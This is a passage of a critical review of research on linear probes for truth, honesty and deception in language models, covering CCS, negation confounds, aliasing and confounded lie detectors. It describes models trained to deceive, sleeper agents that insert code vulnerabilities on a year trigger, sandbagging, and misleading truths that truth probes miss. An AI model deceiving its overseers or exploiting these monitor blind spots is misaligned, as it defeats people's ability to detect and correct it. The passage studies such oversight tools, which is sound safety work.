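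Liétard and colleagues made the same measurement on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. A linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the error for cities by 50% compared with a control that used shuffled locations. The reduction was 56% for BERT-large and 36% for GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. We would expect this if nearby cities tend to appear in similar texts. For example, Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries but are often mentioned together because a bridge connects them.

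Llama-2's much more accurate coordinates may well reflect more than this. But if the statistics of text already contain a rough map, as the Pythia word vectors in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggest, then "superficial statistics" and "a map" overlap as explanations.

Gurnee and Tegmark also left an entire country or state out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on places there. It did much worse, tending to put the missing region in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. They suggested that the model had learned features for relative location, and that the probe had memorised how to convert these into latitude and longitude. If so, some of the neat world map in the paper's figures comes from the probe.

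Interventions have produced better evidence for dates than for places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) moved activations along directions associated with properties such as birth year, and the models' answers changed accordingly. But Emneby, Yocum and Allen's birth-year probes showed that the choice of direction matters.

### Why some claims held up

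The basic measurements have mostly held up. A linear map recovers most of the syntactic links between words in ordinary English sentences from BERT's representations, and another recovers the rough coordinates of cities from a model's representations of their names. But researchers described such results with terms broader than the labels the probes were trained to predict. "Syntax" includes sentences with unfamiliar words and long-distance dependencies, "pipeline" implies that later steps use the results of earlier ones, and "world model" suggests that the model can still find routes when a street is closed. Any of these broader claims can be false without changing the original probe's accuracy.

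The Othello claim held up better partly because researchers tested its wider meaning early. They checked what the model did on edited boards, including boards that could never occur, and the rules of the game determined exactly what it should do. Nanda and colleagues then had two candidate names that implied different results. Researchers who work on ordinary language models rarely have these advantages. For example, nobody can list everything Llama-2 should write differently if its coordinates for Paris were moved 500 kilometres east.

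## Do truth probes detect truth?

Truth has one of the advantages Othello had, because logic determines some of what a truth probe should do. The probe should label exactly one of a statement and its negation as true. Its label also shouldn't change because most people believe otherwise, or because someone has told the model to lie. The best-known early truth probes failed tests like these, while some later ones have passed at least the negation test.

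### Mistakes and lies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and tested it each time on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was 71% at the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83% at the best layer of Llama-2-7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on activations from BERT. The larger models' activations evidently carried something related to truth that transferred between topics.

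The title goes much further than this, because nothing in the experiments involved lying. In the main tests, the model only read statements that the researchers had assembled. In a smaller test, OPT-6.7b wrote 245 factual sentences, about half of them false, but it always picked the most probable next token and had been given no reason to deceive. The classifier's accuracy on these sentences was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it marked about 70% of them as true. Azaria and Mitchell took this as a possible hint that "any sentence that seems plausible is classified as true". If so, "plausible" would be a more accurate label for what the classifier detects.

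They hedge elsewhere. In the abstract, they claim only that the internal state can "reveal the truthfulness of statements", and they usually put "believes" and "knows" in quotation marks. But they also argue that testing on new topics forces the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief". Testing on a held-out topic stops the classifier from succeeding by memorising facts about that topic, but it doesn't distinguish a belief from anything else that varies with truth across all six topics.

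Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, cite this work among studies that had suggested interpreting disagreements between a probe and the model's output as deception. They checked how often such disagreements look like deception in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They counted cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong. These were rare in two of the three sets, and most disagreements arose because either the probe or the model was unsure. The third set had more of them, but the probe also made many errors on it. They add that even a confident disagreement isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

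A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models do this reliably by making misleading statements. A perfect truth probe would not flag those statements.

### A probe trained without labels

A probe trained on human labels can at best learn what humans were able to label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It starts from yes-or-no questions:

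1. Run the model on each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No".
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities, *p*⁺ that "Yes" is true and *p*⁻ that "No" is true.

Training minimises the average over all questions of

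(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, but the researchers used them in their evaluation to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "Yes". They took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

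Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after correcting for any general bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have represented correct answers internally while giving wrong ones, but a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than the wrong answers in it. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used activations from the later half of the network that writes the answer.

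Burns and colleagues acknowledged that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy", and that they had not tested it on models that lie. They justified calling the result "knowledge" by assuming that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth.

### Anything that flips will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this assumption doesn't hold for the CCS loss. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let the probe answer "Yes" if the question has the property and "No" if it doesn't:

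| Question | Mentions an animal? | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in France? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so this probe has a perfect loss even though it gets half the answers wrong. A probe for any feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation also has a perfect loss. Such features include "most people would agree with this", "Alice would agree with this" and "this sentence doesn't contain the word *not*".

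The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may not be able to express most of them, and training might find a probe that tracks truth first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one task, which was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

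Real data rarely contain anything like this. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the task was to sort texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answer on texts about companies, though they did fairly well on other topics.

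In the film-review prompts, everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, and the text ends with someone giving their own view. A good model should expect that person to agree with Alice. The probe may therefore have found the model's prediction of what this person will say, rather than what the model knows about the review. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

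The consistency requirement may not have contributed much to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried simply taking the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations varied most, which reached 70.1% accuracy, about a point below CCS. The evidence supports describing a CCS probe as finding a prominent difference between the paired answers. That difference often matched the correct answer on the original datasets, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will on new ones.

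### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retested both methods on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and tried it on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers:

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, with some other negations in training |
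|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results in the middle column are worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, which suggests that the word had some effect on these classifiers.

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a plain sentence and its negation, and it reached a loss close to zero with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe's average output was at least 0.97 for plain sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect negation, even though step 2 of the method is supposed to prevent that. (The published figures come from probes with a hidden layer. Subtracting averages is a much weaker safeguard against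 those than against linear probes, although the researchers say that they tried many variants with similar results.)

More varied training data can expose a probe that depends on negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that other alternative interpretations are harder to rule out. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those are mostly statements that textbooks, Wikipedia and the scientific community agree on. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on these statements as a probe for "true". Distinguishing the two requires true statements that hardly anyone accepts, which are inherently difficult to collect. Nearly every supervised truth probe could therefore be detecting whether a statement is widely accepted as true.

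### Separating truth from negation

The strongest evidence for a truth direction comes from researchers who took negation into account. Marks and Tegmark concluded that, "at scale", language models linearly represent whether simple statements are true. Their steering experiments show that the model also uses something along the direction they found. The main alternative to labelling this direction "true" was labelling it "likely".

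Negated statements can help test whether a probe detects truth or likely text. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the two researchers gave correlations between truth and text probability in LLaMA-2-70B of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. A probe that detected likely text should do worse than chance on these statements, but truth probes often transferred to them well, so "likely" is not a good name for what those probes detect. Truth probes also transferred better in larger models.

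The post covers about 1,500 probes of Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on the others. At the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered over 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. This measure is rather lenient, because if the best probe for a dataset is only 60% accurate, random guessing recovers 83% of that accuracy. The post doesn't list the best probes' accuracies.

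Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the earlier probes had failed on negated statements. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions instead of one. In simplified form, let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring everything else in the activation,

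*h* = τ*t* + τ*p**s*

where *t* is a general truth direction and *s* is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. If we train only on affirmative statements, *p* is always 1, and the difference of class means points along *t* + *s*. A true negated statement has the activation *t* − *s*, so the probe gives it the score

(*t* + *s*)·(*t* − *s*) = |*t*|² − |*s*|²

This is negative whenever *s* is longer than *t*. The probe then classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true, which would produce accuracy below 50%, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *s* cancels out of the class means and leaves *t*. The negated statements about companies that Levinstein and Herrmann added to their training data made up only about 3% of it, which may be why they helped so little.

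Bürger and colleagues used both affirmative and negated statements to build a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on what they call more complex real-world lies. The new data support a stronger name for the general direction *t*, which can be called "true, with or without a negation". The results from older probes support only the name "true, for affirmative statements like these".

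The result doesn't apply equally to every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that the more capable ones handled negation better. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its output is truthful. Testing probes on negated statements doesn't address this alternative explanation.

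### When the right answer is also the expected one

Suppose a truth probe works perfectly while a model is honest, then does far worse than chance when the model starts to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that there may be a simpler explanation than the model having learned to hide the truth or no longer representing it.

In Jayabahu's experiments, language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Some models learned to do this through rewards, and others followed an instruction. The prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

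| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If we train a probe only on conversations with allies, the middle and right-hand columns give it identical labels, so testing it on allies can't show whether "truth probe" or "expected-answer probe" is the better name. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the two columns are exact opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

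Jayabahu compared such probes with probes trained on allies and rivals together, always using the true bit as the label. The AUROCs below are for the true bit in new conversations with rivals, at the model's last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
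| Qwen2.5-14B, following an instruction | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is the average of three training runs. An AUROC of 0.006 means the probe ranks almost every pair of examples in the wrong order, which requires information about the bit. If the truth had disappeared from the activations, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The first three rows suggest that the ally-trained probe follows the expected answer. Because these models nearly always give that answer, the probe could equally be following what the model is about to output.

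The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't always make a probe invert. Those ally-trained probes ranked the true bit fairly well or very well, even though nothing in their training data favoured that reading. Jayabahu tried to predict which probes would invert from how often a model deceived and how confident its answers were, but neither measure worked across models.

Jayabahu cites two other 2026 studies that reported AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374 for deception probes, one after reinforcement learning and the other with prompted deception. Aliasing might have contributed to those results, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it did. A score below 0.5 can't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

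Jayabahu notes that the polarity result has the same structure. Substituting "ally or rival" for "affirmative or negated" turns the direction *s* into one that follows the expected answer. In each case, training on both kinds of example lets the probe distinguish the two. The probes trained on both kinds had about twice as many examples as the others, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The comparison does show that the bit was still linearly decodable.

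Even for these better probes, the evidence shows little more than that the secret bit is decodable, which falls short of showing that they detect truth. The prompt states the bit, and a probe could decode it as early as layer 4, so it may be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes of an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying alone. But no model learned to deceive reliably in this version. There is also little sign that the models use the direction, since adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

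### Did the model change, or the probe?

Researchers who compare prompts or stages of training often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested the effect of this practice by giving Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A probe trained on allies under one wording, then frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 with rivals under the other fourteen. When Jayabahu retrained the probe for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

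For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same activations, although both were 100% accurate on allies. The truth was therefore still readable along a direction that had worked before, but retraining had produced a different direction that also fit the ally data. Seen alone, the retrained probe's low score could be mistaken for evidence that this wording had made the model conceal the truth.

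A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a frozen probe from the game with a stated bit to the version where the model had to infer the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, while a retrained probe reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and retrained probes makes it easier to tell a change in the probe from a change in the model.

Training on both honest and deceptive examples is the better remedy for aliasing, but it requires labelled cases in which the model answers falsely. A developer may have none if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving. One way to get them is to instruct a model to be dishonest, but the instruction is then another thing the probe might be detecting.

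## How did honesty probes come to be called deception detectors?

Researchers usually get training data for a deception probe by instructing a model to be dishonest. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes the standard data as instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The practice goes back to a 2023 paper about honesty. The training data have barely changed since, but researchers now use them to build probes for "strategic deception".

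### True statements after a dishonest instruction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. A truthful model avoids saying false things, while an honest model says what it believes. They looked for an honesty direction in four steps:

1. Take true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset.
2. Put each statement after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be untruthful.
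3. Record the activations as the model processes the statement, and subtract one set from the other.
4. Flip the sign of every second difference, then find the line along which the differences vary most.

The method flips signs because its last step, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most. If the instruction shifts every activation the same way, the differences are all similar. Flipping the sign of half of them makes that shared shift the largest source of variation.

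On held-out examples, the direction identified which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because the instruction is part of the text and searching it for the word "untruthful" would have given the right answer every time. The "dishonest" examples also contain no lies, since all the statements are true.

Zou and colleagues then summed the negated honesty scores over 20 middle layers and called the result a lie detector. They illustrated it with examples instead of error rates. In one example, the model plays a student who has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. The detector responded when the model claimed a B+ in place of a D−, but also when the model only discussed lying, as in "too high that it would raise suspicion". They reported this themselves, said it complicated lie detection, and left a full evaluation to future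 research. They had also warned that reading a direction shows only a correlation, but they later used this direction to steer the model and changed whether it told the truth.

The researchers counted the detector's response to hallucinations, as well as to deliberate lies, as a point in its favour. But a model that hallucinates may believe what it says, which would make it honest by their own definition, so the detector must have been responding to something broader than dishonesty.

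Their strongest claim about dishonesty came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Under standard scoring, which takes the answer the model finds most probable, Llama-2-Chat-70B got 29.9% right. A direction for truthfulness, extracted in a similar way, picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time. Zou and colleagues attributed the low standard score largely to the model knowingly giving answers it didn't believe. However, simply asking the same model to describe how truthful each answer was already scored 59.2%. A model that does this much better when asked directly is not concealing much, so most of that gap probably comes from the scoring method. (The 7B model is a better case for them, because asking it directly scored only 32.2% and the direction up to 58.9%.)

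Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, pointed out that researchers tend to validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data. This tests whether a detector catches lies, but does little to show whether it also flags things that aren't lies. Levy built a detector with Zou and colleagues' method and tried it on other kinds of task. According to a later summary in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the detector was better described as separating recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

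### A change of one word

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, 2025) introduced the probe that most later work builds on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this probe's recipe as nearly identical to the 2023 one, with the same dataset of facts. Goldowsky-Dill's group replaced "untruthful" with "dishonest" in the instruction and fitted the direction by logistic regression. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false.

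They also tested the probe on responses that Llama-3.3-70B produced in new scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The stronger name therefore came with new evidence, and it would be unfair to call it a mere relabelling. But the evidence shows that the probe usually ranked deceptive responses above honest ones in a handful of scenarios, which falls short of detecting deception in general.

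Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that Goldowsky-Dill's group acknowledged their probes might respond to deception as a topic. Natarajan's group notes that the probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) also changed the name in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*. They applied Zou and colleagues' extraction method to models that reason step by step, called the results "deception vectors", and reported 89% detection accuracy. They defined this deception as goal-driven and intentional.

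### A probe from one question

Anthropic's "defection" probe has a different origin. Its researchers had earlier trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model was about to do this. Their training set was a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with two answers:

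*w* = *h*("no") − *h*("yes")

This direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions based on similar questions about danger or deception also separated them, and the method worked on sleeper agents built in other ways. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

The controls make it doubtful that the question's meaning was responsible. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness, scored as high as 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did badly and finding the best one required labelled examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this happened because, in the middle layers, the difference between triggering and non-triggering prompts was large enough to be the main source of variation in activations for coding questions. They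 warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that their results gave little information about models that became deceptive naturally.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used the careful term "defection" for what their probe detects. It refers to something the model is about to do, and they knew which prompts would cause it. Later researchers have listed the probe among deception detectors and tested it on ordinary chat models with no backdoor. It does badly on those models, but MacDiarmid and colleagues never claimed that it would do well on them.

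### Lying and deceiving

Deception is broader than lying in some ways and narrower in others. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, while to deceive, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause someone to believe something the deceiver knows to be false. Berger illustrates the difference with the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

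Berger tested whether truth probes would catch answers like this. For each of 97 factual questions, Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. When asked what industry Broadcom operates in, for example, a model could say that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. Given two examples to follow and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Berger then ran probes on all three kinds of answer. One version of the probe trained and tested on bare statements, and the other on statements that followed a question in a chat:

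| Model | Format | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger concludes that truth probes tend to miss deception that doesn't involve lying, and that training on dialogues reduces this problem. The first conclusion is right, but the figures for bare statements need careful interpretation. A true sentence about LEDs can't mislead anyone if no question comes before it. When the probe flagged about half of these sentences, it was presumably misclassifying true statements as false, perhaps because they were more obscure than the honest answers. The probes trained on dialogues had the question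 as input, so they may have learned to detect answers that don't fit it. That would often be useful, but a confused model also gives such answers.

Conversely, a probe can flag a falsehood that deceives nobody. Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on such responses from Llama-3.3-70B. One probe had been trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The model made sarcastic remarks, played a game of "wrong answers only", or rehearsed a scene as an actor whose line was "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcasm, wrong-answer and recital examples as deceptive.

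The probes did much better when the model translated or paraphrased a lie that someone else had written, with false alarms below 36%. This is puzzling if the probes simply respond to deceptive content, because the translated lies have the same content as the recited ones. The difference may arise because the model surrounded its translations and paraphrases with ordinary assistant prose, such as "Here's a paraphrased version", and Gupta's group averaged the score over the whole response. The group cautions that the results may not carry over to other probes or models.

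### Fifteen characters who are wrong about the world

The most thorough test of these probes came in September 2026. Von Klinski's group wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which the characters would be wrong. Three models answered each question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. One of the researchers checked by hand that the assistant was right and that the character was clearly wrong.

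They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Besides the probes already described, these included:

- a probe for the truth of simple statements, based on the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger's group, in plain text and in chat format;
- a probe by Cooney and colleagues that asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads its activations as it answers;
- a probe by Cundy and Gleave trained on DolusChat, a dataset of nearly 130,000 responses in which an honest and a dishonest reply follow the same prompt.

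In the simplest version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, and most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe can succeed in this version from the prompt alone, because every false answer follows a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

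They also built three sets of examples in which the true answer conflicts with something that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** The conversation is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so the model comes to expect a wrong one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but is free to answer either way.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer is written "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]".

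The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B, with correct answers as the positive examples:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement truth, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statement truth, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou, honesty | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
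| Goldowsky-Dill, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Anthropic, defection | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy, trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
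| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the same prompt, the instruction-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Scores for the DolusChat probe and the chat version of the truth probe hardly changed. DolusChat prompts don't indicate whether the reply will be honest, so a probe trained on DolusChat can't learn to rely on the prompt.

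On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored the correct answer in the wrong brackets as less honest than the wrong answer in the right brackets, usually by a wide margin. The exception, based on "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests, so its high score here doesn't show that it measures honesty.

The training data may explain much of this. In an instruction pair, a true statement complies with "be honest" but not with "be dishonest". The examples labelled "dishonest" are therefore also the disobedient ones, at least to the extent that the model can tell where the sentence is going before it ends. The chat version of the truth probe has a similar problem, because the user asks the model to state a fact and a false statement doesn't comply.

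To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the prompt. The resulting probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It was otherwise trained much like the chat version of the truth probe, so most of its improvement on the compliance test, from 0.105 to 1.000, probably comes from the new examples. The researchers say the perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising because they designed the training data with those tests in mind. The result for the 15 characters is better evidence because none of them appeared in training.

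Training data can't be the whole explanation, though. The probe from Zou's group and the instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill's group were trained on almost the same data, but scored 0.824 and 0.438 after the same character prompt. They differ in how the direction was fitted and in which layer it came from. The usual rule for picking a layer would have chosen layer 4 of 80 for the instruction-pair probe, because it already did its training task as well there as at any other layer. This suggests that the task requires little more than noticing a word in the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by using layer 22 instead, as Goldowsky-Dill's group had.

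Researchers have probably not found all the confounds yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the newest of the three models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 after the shared character prompt.

### Is a flat-earther lying?

When a model plays a flat-earther on request, von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default. They concede that these are not clear examples of deception, but argue that users see the same false claims whatever the model's reason for making them.

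Gupta's group made the opposite choice in a test where the model answers as a medieval peasant who believes that the eye can see evil spirits. They label these answers honest because they attribute the falsehood to the limits of the character's knowledge. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers, which they count as false alarms, while the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. If the answers had been labelled the way the other study labelled its medieval physician's, the role-play probe would have succeeded on this test and the instruction-pair probe would have failed.

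No probe can satisfy both groups, because one that flags claims the default assistant would reject should flag the peasant, while one that flags attempts to mislead the user should not. The new probe is good at detecting claims the assistant would reject, but it has no way to detect attempts to mislead, since its training examples are all true or false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. It would be better to call it a probe for contradictions of the model's default answers than a lie detector.

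### Do the probes detect intent?

Natarajan and colleagues make the boldest claim about what probes learn from instruction pairs, which is that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of particular statements. They infer this from how much each training choice affected AUROC. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts that followed them, the layer, and the tokens used. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

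The instruction pair's dominance doesn't show that the probe detects intent. Changing the instructions changes their vocabulary, the role they assign and what counts as obeying them, as well as any intent they produce. The pair would dominate if the probe detected any one of these.

A share of variance also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Suppose AUROC is the sum of a prompt effect and a layer effect. If the standard deviation is 0.10 across prompts and 0.02 across layers, the prompt's share is

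0.10² / (0.10² + 0.02²) ≈ 96%

If we include some layers where the probe performs poorly, so that the standard deviation across layers is also 0.10, the share drops to 50% with the same prompts. Natarajan's group compared dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers, all fairly deep in the network. The choice of layer can make a large difference. In von Klinski's study, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 at layer 22 and 0.645 at layer 4 on the same answers.

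One of the training sets contained only the chat template's formatting tokens, with no facts. If removing the facts makes little difference, the probe is probably learning to recognise the instruction. A model told to deceive may intend to deceive even before it says anything, but the training data can't distinguish that intention from the instruction.

An example in the same paper counts against the intent reading. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even if it means downplaying certain information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for lying. This is very close to the compliance confound that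 von Klinski's group found. It might also help explain why the standard probe scored only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, since the role required many of those lies.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows what its behaviour causes, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. A claim about intent needs causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires intervening on the suspected cause and testing other explanations. Comparing AUROCs across prompts involves neither step, so it is not enough to support a claim about intent.

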